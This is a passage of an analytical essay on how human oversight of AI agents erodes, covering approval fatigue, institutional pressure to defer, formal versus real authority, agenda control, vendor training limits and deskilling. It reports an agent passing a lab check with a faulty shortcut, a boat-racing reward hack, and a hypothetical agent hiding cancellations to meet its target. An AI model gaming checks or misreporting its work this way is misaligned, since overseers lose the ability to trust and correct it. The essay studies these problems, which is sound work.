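*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are for harmless routine commands and deserve approval, so the figure means little by itself. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Plans may need more changes than commands do, but the contrast suggests that people who readily approve small requests can still be demanding about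 larger, rarer ones.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 requests. An automated check, which some users already had instead of permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

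Developers at work may well do better than 13.6%, because the company was promoting that check and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who get through 50 requests in a session may be the ones who click fastest. But real users also show signs of impatience. In 25% of interactive sessions, users start the agent with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve automatically in about 20% of sessions and that this share grows with experience, presumably in part because their trust is justified.

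In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual subscribers and small teams, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its own figures support the decision. The testers refused only six commands that the check let through, so keeping them as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But an organisation can wear out its reviewers with requests and then truthfully report that they add almost nothing. The experiment only partly settles whether the same testers would have caught more dangerous commands if they had seen five requests instead of fifty, since they missed five out of six even early in a session.

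### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose the nurse does have ten minutes for a proposal and is still unsure about it. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, c_a the cost of approving a bad proposal and c_o the cost of overriding a good one. Approving has an expected cost of p × c_a and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_o, so overriding is better when

p > c_o / (c_a + c_o).

For the hospital, a mistaken override means a short delay, a loss of 1, and a mistaken approval means harm to a patient, a loss of 10. Its threshold for overriding is therefore a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, that the proposal is bad. For the nurse, stopping a good proposal is a loss of 5, because a surgeon complains, she has to write a justification and her manager asks why her ward is behind. Approving a bad one is a loss of only 1, because the harm may appear weeks later, nobody may connect it with her, and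 she can say that the agent is nearly always right. Her threshold is therefore 5/6, or about 83%.

When a proposal has a 9% to 83% chance of being faulty, the nurse has a personal reason to approve it even though the hospital would want it stopped. If 100 proposals each had a 30% chance of being faulty, the hospital would lose 300 by approving them all and 70 by rejecting them all. The nurse would lose 30 by approving them and 350 by rejecting them. She may understand the risk, and she needn't be lazy or unusually selfish. The figures are invented, but the thresholds depend only on the ratio between the loss from approving a faulty proposal and the loss from rejecting a sound one, and it is common for overrides to cause trouble at once and bad approvals to cause it later or never.

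An institution might try to correct this by holding the reviewer responsible for the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes one danger of doing so. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

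A moral crumple zone increases the blame reviewers face for a bad approval, which may make them more cautious, but caution is useful only if they can tell good proposals from bad ones. With 54 seconds for each proposal, the nurse may know only that about 2% of them, or eight in 400, are faulty. In that case p is 2% every time, and more blame won't help her pick out the faulty ones. She approves everything whether her threshold is 83% or 9%. If the penalty for a mistaken override stays at 5, the blame for a bad approval has to exceed 245 before her threshold falls below 2%, and then she should reject everything.

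### Police ratings in Spain and care forecasts in the United States

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be abused again. An officer asks her a series of questions, and software turns the answers into a rating from no risk to extreme risk. Officers check discreetly on women with the lowest ratings from time to time, while those with the highest receive an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officers can raise a rating if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic one in 95% of cases.

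Officials gave the same figure a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star. About 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% of those with a low one had reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women assessed by the system. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low rating.

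These figures show that the ratings were often badly wrong, but not how often an officer had good reason to change one. Nobody has published how many of the 55 files contained a warning that the officer saw and disregarded. A 95% acceptance rate could be reasonable if officers seldom knew anything that the questionnaire had missed. Raising a rating commits a police force to more visits and equipment, so an officer with a heavy caseload has a reason to leave it unchanged. The published figures can't separate this effect of workload from automation bias.

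The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness. The Interior Ministry called the changes a scheduled update, according to Spain in English (2025), and credited VioGén with helping under-resourced police forces protect women at risk. The ministry has a point, because an overstretched officer might do worse without a rating. However, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* recounts that the foundation had repeatedly offered a free and confidential internal audit since 2018, and that the ministry welcomed the idea but never took it up.

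In the American case, the alleged pressure was explicit. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. One former case manager said the company had dismissed her for missing the target. If that is accurate, an employee could lose her job for mistakenly overriding the forecast, but the target did not penalise her for mistakenly approving it.

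Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They alleged that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the first figure doesn't give nH Predict's error rate, though the lawsuit suggested it did. UnitedHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions but is a guide that helps carers and families anticipate what a patient will need, and that staff base their decisions on the government's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the families' contract claims to proceed and dismissed most of the others.

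VioGén and nH Predict were both far simpler than a highly capable agent. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that it uses a "simple algorithm", which gives more weight to the answers that research has linked to repeat offending, and nH Predict compared patients with similar ones in a database. A police officer who has just spoken to a frightened woman, or a therapist who has watched a patient try to climb stairs, may have more information about the case than the software does. These examples suggest that institutions can create strong pressure to defer even without a large capability gap. With such a gap, overseers would also lose their confidence that they know better, which is one of the few things that help them resist the pressure.

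### What it takes to check an agent's method

Police officers and case managers had to judge a single number, but an agent's work has many steps and takes longer to check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

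Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent passed because its final figures fell within the permitted margin of error. When the researchers reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". That fly happened to move at about the average speed, and the same shortcut with a different fly would have given a false answer.

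Another task required the agent to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could catch many errors with a glance at a graph, because a walking fly alternates its left and right legs and their two lines should therefore rise and fall in turn. But the graph would still look right if every label were off by one video frame. An agent can cause this error by moving data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, without adjusting for the difference.

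The laboratory's researchers had specialist knowledge, and the purpose of their project was to examine the agents' work. They were not under the pressures that premise 3 describes, so the fieldwork is not evidence that busy people approve too much. It indicates how much time and expertise an institution must pay for to catch faults of this kind. A laboratory that used the agent to get through its data faster would have had good reason to stop checking at the permitted margin, and the faulty analysis passed that check.

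Passi and Singh argue that companies that build agents tend to provide buttons for pausing and approving because these are easier to design than a usable account of what the agent has done. The user can then intervene but doesn't know when to, and risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

### Competition between organisations

A hospital or company that wanted to review its agents properly might hesitate if its competitors did not. Suppose careful review would cost each of two rival firms £5 million a year and save it £8 million in mistakes. Review also slows a firm down, so if only one firm reviews, it loses £4 million of business to the other. The table shows the first firm's yearly gain in millions of pounds, compared with neither firm reviewing.

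| | Rival reviews | Rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| First firm reviews | 3 | −1 |
| First firm doesn't review | 4 | 0 |

The first firm is £1 million better off without review, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so neither reviews, although each would gain £3 million if both did. The incentive to review is weaker still when some of the £8 million in harm falls on patients or customers and never appears in the firm's accounts.

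Some evidence suggests that firms feel this pressure. He and colleagues note that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, and that the online retail platform Shopify began expecting every employee to use AI effectively. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use its automated check instead of permission requests produce about 25% more pull requests, though customers who chose it may have been more productive anyway. Passi and Singh believe that the market often rewards agents that finish work seamlessly over agents whose work people can inspect. None of this evidence directly measures whether competition has reduced review.

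Competition could also favour careful firms if customers could tell which ones they were. A hospital choosing between two suppliers might well pay more for the one whose staff catch most planted faults, but few buyers currently have such figures. The company that He and colleagues studied measured its progress by merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in speed but not the drop in how much of the code people read.

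### Can good management remove the pressure?

These pressures could be blamed on bad management, since no institution has to send a nurse 400 proposals a day or penalise her for stopping one. Reid et al. recommend capping each person's review load and, when the agents exceed the cap, slowing them down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Reviewers should also have the authority to stop an agent and reverse what it has done. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations treat oversight as part of a person's job, with its own time and training, instead of adding it to a full workload. He et al. suggest pairing any output target with targets for how much people review and how thoroughly.

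The reply is right that workload and blame are matters of policy, and a hospital could change both next month without making its agent any less capable. But the changes have to be large. In the earlier example, if the nurse's penalty for a mistaken approval stays at 1, the hospital must cut her penalty for a mistaken override from 5 to 0.1 before her threshold matches its own. If a manager promises to be understanding about overrides and this lowers the penalty only to 2, the nurse's threshold is still 67%. To address workload, the hospital has to employ 12 reviewers, accept a far slower agent, or decide openly which changes nobody will check.

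The software company was well placed to manage this, with money, willing staff and a year's notice. It set its target for the amount of code it produced and put no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer who submitted code. The company added reviewers and built an automated review system, but the number of pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of people reviewing them, and by the end of that period nearly a third went through without any human review. One company's experience can't establish what others will do.

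## How control passes to the better informed party

When a board approves plans without checking them, the law still treats the decisions as the board's. According to premise 4, real authority has already passed to another party. Scholars explained how this happens between people long before AI agents existed, and in their accounts a superior can lose control without being lazy, biased or afraid of blame.

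### Officials who know more than their masters

In *Bureaucracy*, an extract from *Economy and Society* (1921/22), the German sociologist Max Weber put the political master in the position of "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether officials served a king, an elected president, a parliament or a people with the right to dismiss them. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but they came to little because his officials, who had no right to overrule him, ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

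Weber thought an absolute monarch was weaker against his officials than a constitutional one, because he learned about the administration only from the administrators, while the constitutional king could also listen to their public critics. Officials understood this, so they guarded their secrets and resisted parliaments that tried to question outside experts. Rulers responded by assembling councils of experts who kept one another in check. A hospital board that gets all its papers from its AI agent is in roughly the same position as the absolute monarch.

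Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to give anyone power. Slave economies depended on slaves, but the slaves did not rule. The hospital's heavy use of its bed-planning agent is therefore poor evidence that anyone has taken control from the board. Weber's officials also had ambitions and secrets, which the agent may lack. Economists have since shown that control can pass to a subordinate who has neither, because a sensible superior decides how much is worth finding out.

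### A model of formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) built on Weber's account. In its model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent (in economics, anyone who acts for somebody else) investigates the options and recommends one. In the hospital, the board is the principal, the AI is the agent, and the projects are possible plans for the week.

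At first neither side knows what any plan is worth. The board puts some effort into finding out, and with probability E it learns the value of every plan. Otherwise it learns nothing, and the plans all look alike to it. The agent learns the values with probability e. The week can then go in three ways:

- The board knows the values and picks the plan it likes best, which is worth B.
- Only the agent knows. It proposes its own favourite and the board approves, which is worth αB to the board on average.
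- Neither knows. Nothing changes, which is worth 0.

The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's favourite plan serves the board. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the agent and the board favour the same plan, and if they favour different plans, the agent's is worth nothing to the board.

An uninformed board approves because it fears choosing something worse. Suppose a hospital board can't tell three plans apart. One is worth 100, one is worth 80, and the third would leave a ward without staff and cost the hospital 500. The agent proposes the plan worth 80. If the board refused it and picked one of the other two at random, it would lose 200 on average, so it does better to approve, even though a better plan exists.

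If finding out costs the board g(E), its expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

Extra effort gives the board a better chance of getting B, but it would have got eαB on average without looking. The return on informing itself is therefore

B(1 − αe),

which falls as the agent improves. The board should keep investigating until this return equals the cost of a little more effort.

### What happens when the agent improves

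Let B = 100, α = 0.8 and g(E) = 50E². Then g′(E) = 100E, so the best choice of effort is E = 1 − 0.8e. The table compares a weaker agent that learns the values 50% of the time with a stronger one that learns them 95% of the time.

| | Weaker agent (e = 0.5) | Stronger agent (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Board knows the values and decides | 60% | 24% |
| Board approves the agent's plan unchecked | 20% | 72% |
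| Neither knows, so nothing changes | 20% | 4% |
| Board's expected payoff | 58 | 79 |

The board has the same formal rights in both columns, and no member behaves unreasonably. The agent's share of the decisions rises from 20% to 72% because the board gains less by investigating. The board is also better off, mostly because the effort it spends investigating falls from 18 to about 3. The value of the decisions rises only from 76 to about 82.

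This supports premise 4, but Aghion and Tirole's definition of real authority also covers harmless cases. If α were 1, the agent would decide nearly everything but always choose what the board would have chosen. A more useful measure is how often the agent's plan goes through when an informed board would have preferred another. In the simplest version of the model, that happens in 4% of weeks with the weaker agent and 14% with the stronger one.

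The board's effort depends on what it believes about α, and that belief could be wrong. If α is really 0.2 but the board believes it is 0.8, the board investigates only enough to learn the values 24% of the time, and its payoff is about 36 instead of the 79 it expected. Without an agent, it would have got 50 by doing all the work itself. If it had known the true α, it would have raised E to 0.81 and got about 52. So a board that trusts a very capable agent too much can end up worse off than it would with no agent.

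The board's chance of discovering its mistake depends on how often it still investigates. In about 12 weeks of the year, both the board and the stronger agent know the values, so the board can compare the agent's favourite with its own. It expects to disagree in two or three of those weeks but actually disagrees in nine or ten, which it should notice. But if it believed that α was 0.98 and the agent knew the values 99% of the time, it would investigate only enough to learn the values in one or two weeks a year. A real board would find the mistake even harder to discover, because it can't compare a plan with every alternative.

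The calculation treats e as fixed, but in the paper the agent chooses it. A human subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less, because there is little point in preparing a proposal that the boss will overrule. This is one of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for a boss to give up some control. An AI agent doesn't reduce its effort when the board rejects its plans, so the hospital gains less from holding back than a company with human managers does. The supplier's staff might still neglect features that customers keep overruling.

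An uninformed board can also keep some power through its formal authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that if the agent has evidence the principal can verify, the principal may refuse to approve anything until that evidence rules out the harmful projects. The hospital board could demand a computer check of staffing levels, which would rule out the plan that costs 500 but wouldn't help the board choose between the plans worth 80 and 100.

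### Conditions that give a subordinate more control

Aghion and Tirole describe several features of an organisation that increase a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps the right to decide. The most familiar is overload. If the board divides its effort equally among four agents as good as the stronger one, for beds, theatres, purchasing and outpatient clinics, its chance of knowing the values in each field falls from 24% to 6%, and each agent settles 89% of the decisions in its field. The reviewers at the software company whose workload doubled were in a similar position. In the model, a firm does best when its boss is somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss has to leave subordinates alone, and they work harder as a result. With AI agents, overseers still lose control but get little of this benefit.

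Urgency has a similar effect when a plan can't start until the board has finished checking it. Suppose an hour of checking gives the board about a one in ten chance of learning the values. With α at 0.8, an hour's delay loses 0.8 of the value of an hour under the best plan. Finding the best plan gains 0.2 for each remaining hour, so the expected gain is 0.02 times the number of hours left. Checking is worthwhile only if the decision will matter for more than 40 hours. If a burst pipe closes a ward and the agent proposes where to put the patients for the next 24 hours, the board should approve at once. If α is 0.95, the break-even point is 190 hours, which is longer than a week, so a board that trusted its agent this much would have no reason to delay even the weekly plan.

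The paper's abstract also lists lenient rules. The body describes a related arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can reverse the action later, but at some loss. The hospital might let the agent publish the nurses' shifts directly. Once forty nurses have arranged their childcare around those shifts, changing them might cause a loss equivalent to 30. The board would then tolerate any plan up to 30 worse than the best one, even if it knew exactly what was wrong.

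A superior may also hold back to protect a reputation for rarely interfering. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who intervene only in important matters, so that subordinates keep taking the initiative in the rest. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the boss knows of a better option and chooses not to insist on it. The hospital's agent needs no such encouragement, but the board might still hold back for the sake of the planning manager, who chose the agent's settings and may take each rejected plan as a criticism.

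In this model, better measurement of performance can weaken the principal's control. When the principal can reward measured results, the subordinate has more reason to find good projects and the principal has less reason to monitor. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters gave its established businesses little attention and managed them through strict budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, whose results were harder to measure. A hospital that pays a supplier to reduce waiting times, and can measure those times well, may likewise feel able to stop reading the supplier's plans, but this is reasonable only if the measurements cover what the board cares about.

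Several superiors can be less watchful than one. Nine board members who share the benefit of a good plan may each hope that another will read it. In the example with the stronger agent, a single person who received the whole benefit would learn the values 24% of the time. If each of nine members received a ninth of the benefit but bore the full burden of their own effort, the chance that at least one learned the values would be only about 18%. But nine members could be better informed than one if each found a little reading easy and more reading very hard. A finance director and a medical director with different aims might each investigate more because they distrust the other, or they might leave the agent's plan in place because they can't agree on a replacement.

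### Control over the menu

Once the board in this model knows the plans' values, it can choose any of them. A real board can choose only from the plans in its papers, so whoever selects those plans has some control even over a board that reads every page. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) makes a similar argument about cities. It holds that people exercise power by winning open disputes and also by keeping issues from coming up for decision, which researchers will miss if they study only the disputes.

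Aghion and Tirole face the same difficulty in discussing how to measure real authority. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but add that the count needs correcting because subordinates don't put forward projects they expect to be overruled on. The hospital board's approval of every plan could mean that it has no control, or that the agent has learned what the board would reject and never proposes it. In the second case, the board would have considerable influence without ever using its veto.

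Whoever controls which options are presented can decide the outcome, even when everyone understands the options. Suppose there are three plans, one giving priority to hip patients, one to eye patients and one to heart patients, and the nine board members rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | Hips | Eyes | Hearts |
| Three members | Eyes | Hearts | Hips |
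| Three members | Hearts | Hips | Eyes |

If the agent offers hips and eyes, hips wins by six votes to three. Eyes beats hearts by the same margin, and hearts beats hips by the same margin. The members vote freely each time, but the agent determines the result by choosing which pair to offer. Asking an agent to return contested choices to the board as two plans, as suggested earlier, therefore doesn't guarantee that the board decides. Preferences often won't form a circle like this, but even a plan that would beat all the others can't win if nobody offers it.

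Before a customer uses an AI system, its vendor may already have limited what it recommends. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) defines its title phrase as the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce after its vendor has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. The customer can change the instructions and the users can change their questions, but neither can change that training. Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is within the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Each system answered 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of business pressure, such as a threat of bankruptcy.

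| System | Dilemmas where it favoured the option in line with vendors' values | Cases where pressure reversed that preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Park describes the vendor's influence as a budget κ (kappa), the furthest that a customer's instructions can move a system's probabilities from their default. The measure of distance is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. If the system recommends an option with probability p by default, instructions can bring the alternative level with it only if

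κ ≥ ½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))].

The threshold rises from 0.51 when p is 0.9 to 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a firm default is much harder to overturn than a moderate one. Customers can't observe κ, so they can use the formula to understand why a default might resist pressure but not to measure any vendor's actual limit.

These results don't show that the systems were wrong to resist, since a hospital would want an agent that kept recommending the safe option when somebody mentioned shareholders. The untrained Llama model may also have looked flexible because its initial preferences were weak. In dilemmas where it initially favoured the option in line with vendors' values, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a small change was enough to reverse the majority. All four systems were small models. Every prompt also contained both options, so the experiment measured which option a system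 would endorse, not which ones it would leave out of a list.

The ranking test is more relevant to the hospital. Park asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups in eight company decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of answers and customers first in 8%. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%. The rankings overall were about as far from equal treatment as before, so training changed whom the model favoured without making it neutral. A hospital that bought such a system would get an order of priority its board had never discussed. Clear instructions might override it, but Park didn't test that in the ranking task.

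### An agent with no interests of its own

In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates recommend projects that further their careers or spare them work. A natural objection is that an AI agent has no career and no wish to avoid work, so it has no reason to prefer a plan that is worse for the board. If so, α is 1 and the board loses nothing by approving the agent's plan.

The objection does not distinguish between two explanations for a low α. For α to be low, the agent's favourite plan need only be worth less to the board, on average, than the best plan, and a badly specified goal can cause this as easily as selfishness can. Wuttke and colleagues call the resulting difference in preferences technically induced rather than motivational. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an AI system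 for scoring points. The system circled the same targets because this scored more points than finishing the race, not because it had a private interest in circling.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's goal to a contract. A contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday may not mention hurricanes or rotten peas, because nobody can foresee every circumstance and writing them all down would cost too much. When the contract is between people, courts and custom fill many of the gaps. Designers of AI systems leave similar gaps for similar reasons, and also because current methods can't specify some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified goals are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, α will usually be below 1 even when everyone involved means well.

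An agent with a misspecified goal can also behave somewhat like a subordinate with interests of its own. Suppose a hospital rewards its agent for short average waits, and the board then objects to cancelled operations. The agent might move patients to a "provisional" list, where removing them doesn't count as a cancellation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call systems "weakly strategic" when they do well by their stated goal at the expense of what people wanted. A system can do this without being able to deceive anyone or rewrite its own goal.

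The objection still has some force, because an AI agent may well have a higher α than a human planner who does favours for friendly surgeons, and the hospital would then be right to rely on it more. It also matters whether the agent's departures from the board's wishes follow a pattern. If the agent always postpones the longest operations, the hospital is following a priority that the board did not choose, whereas occasional random mistakes only make the plans worse.

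### Who gains

When real authority leaves the board, it may go to the agent, to its developer or to the manager who configures it. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that AI agents shift power within an organisation to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. The proposal is untested, but it fits Weber's observation that an efficient bureaucracy works for anyone who gains control of it. Weber wrote that an occupying army need only replace the top officials. Taking over an AI agent could be even easier, since a manager with the right password might redirect a whole hospital's planning in an afternoon.

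The test suggested earlier, of changing the board's priorities and seeing whether the plans follow, also works for the manager and the supplier.

| What changes | Who has real authority if the plans follow |
|---|---|
| The board's stated priorities | The board |
| The targets in the agent's settings | The manager who sets them |
| The model, after an update by the supplier | The supplier |

More than one of these changes may affect the plans, because people can share real authority. If the plans kept serving the same unwanted aim no matter what the board, the manager and the supplier changed, the agent itself would be the best explanation. For a bed planner, this is by far the least likely result.

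Another sign, which Aghion and Tirole suggest, is whom people in the organisation try to please. If surgeons who want more theatre time have stopped lobbying board members and started taking the planning manager to lunch, they probably know who makes the decisions. The manager may have gained this power by accident, because the agent's settings needed numbers that the board had never chosen.

A developer gains control when its training settles questions that its customers believe they are deciding. Park calls this stacked delegation, because a hospital delegates to a system whose limits a vendor has set. In the standard theory of delegation, the principal writes the contract and the agent can accept or reject it. Wuttke and colleagues point out that a government buying AI often has to accept the vendor's standard product, so its bargaining position is weaker than the theory assumes. A developer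 that supplies two hundred hospitals could change the priorities of all of them with one update, perhaps without intending to. Its control is limited if customers can switch to a competitor, but a hospital that never notices the change has no reason to switch.

Sometimes nobody gains control. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes decisions that go wrong even though each contributor has done competent work. He has no data, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. For example, a hospital's forecast might predict 120 emergency admissions if flu stays rare. An AI agent's summary gives only the number, a manager's covering note says there are enough beds, and the board approves the plan without being told about the flu condition. Hill calls this loss of assumptions and doubts "qualification attrition", and notes that it can happen in a long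 report as easily as in a short one.

The board has lost control over how much risk to take with the winter's beds, even though no one in this example has imposed a priority on the hospital. If the board asked who had decided to run that risk, the forecaster could point to the original wording, and the manager could point to the agent's summary. Replacing the manager or the supplier might not help, because their replacements could shorten the warning in the same way.

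## Loss of skill and the difficulty of taking decisions back

A hospital board that finds it has lost control of its bed planning can still reject the AI agent's plans or cancel the contract. According to premise 5, these rights become harder to use the longer the agent does the work, because the people who could replace it get out of practice or leave.

### Hard cases without the practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses automation in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Operators are left with rare, difficult cases and lose the routine work that prepared them. After years of watching a machine, a skilled operator may have become inexperienced by the time a fault demands more skill than usual.

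Classroom training doesn't fully solve this, because in Bainbridge's view people gain this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the operators of her day relied on skills they had built up through years of manual work, and that their successors would never have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Some came in up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time for that. Similarly, a hospital planner who has moved patients around all week knows which ward is about to run short, while one who has only read the agent's summaries may not.

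Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the hospital's agent covers a growing shortage of nurses by booking agency nurses, the plans will look normal until the agency has nobody left to send. Bainbridge adds that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Her paper explains how skill could decline but doesn't measure it. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bed planning consists almost entirely of thinking, so these results are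 more worrying for the hospital than for a job that depends on manual skill.

### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop in which weakened oversight affects how developers train later systems. Their evidence is uneven, and only some of it concerns agents.

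| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Is it about agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers stop examining each step | Studies of developers who use coding agents | Yes |
| Long use erodes the skills that checking requires | Endoscopists with detection software, older research on automation, people writing essays with a chatbot | No |
| Developers learn from the approvals of weakened overseers | Developers commonly train models on human feedback and evaluate agents by how users respond | Partly |
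| Later agents become easier to approve and harder to check | Users' preference for chatbots that flatter them | No |

The best evidence on agents comes from research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, cited by Mitchell and colleagues. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts show that people check less, but not that they have become less able to check. The essay study found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote with a language model, but this could just mean that they were doing less of the work.

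The feedback loop can arise even if nobody wants tired overseers. Suppose the hospital's supplier tries two styles of summary, and 10 in every 100 plans are faulty with either style. An alert board rejects eight of the ten faulty plans whichever style it reads, so it approves 92% of plans. A tired board rejects five when the summary sets out doubts about the plan, and so approves 95%, but it rejects only one when the summary is short and confident, and so approves 99%. If the supplier keeps the style that wins more approvals, it will choose the confident one. The plans will be no better, and a tired board will miss nine out of ten faulty ones.

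Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and nobody has yet shown it operating in a deployed agent. Sharma and colleagues' test of one of Anthropic's scoring models also gave it little support. Developers can also train agents on automated tests, which aren't affected by fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers increasingly replace human feedback with AI feedback, which they see as a reason to doubt that people will correct the problem. But this change also weakens the loop, because careless human approvals matter less if training depends less on them.

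One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This difference is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't establish that overseers' skills will keep declining.

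### What happened when endoscopists worked without AI

Direct evidence of lost skill is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found it in only one study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare how doctors performed without it before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

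Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after they began using it, that share was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

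After AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. They had done at least as well before it arrived as they now did with it, so the software seems to help only in comparison with their later unaided work. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already got used to having it. The hospital would face the same problem if it waited until its planners were out of practice before comparing their weeks with weeks planned by the agent, because the results would overstate the agent's benefits.

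The Polish result has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

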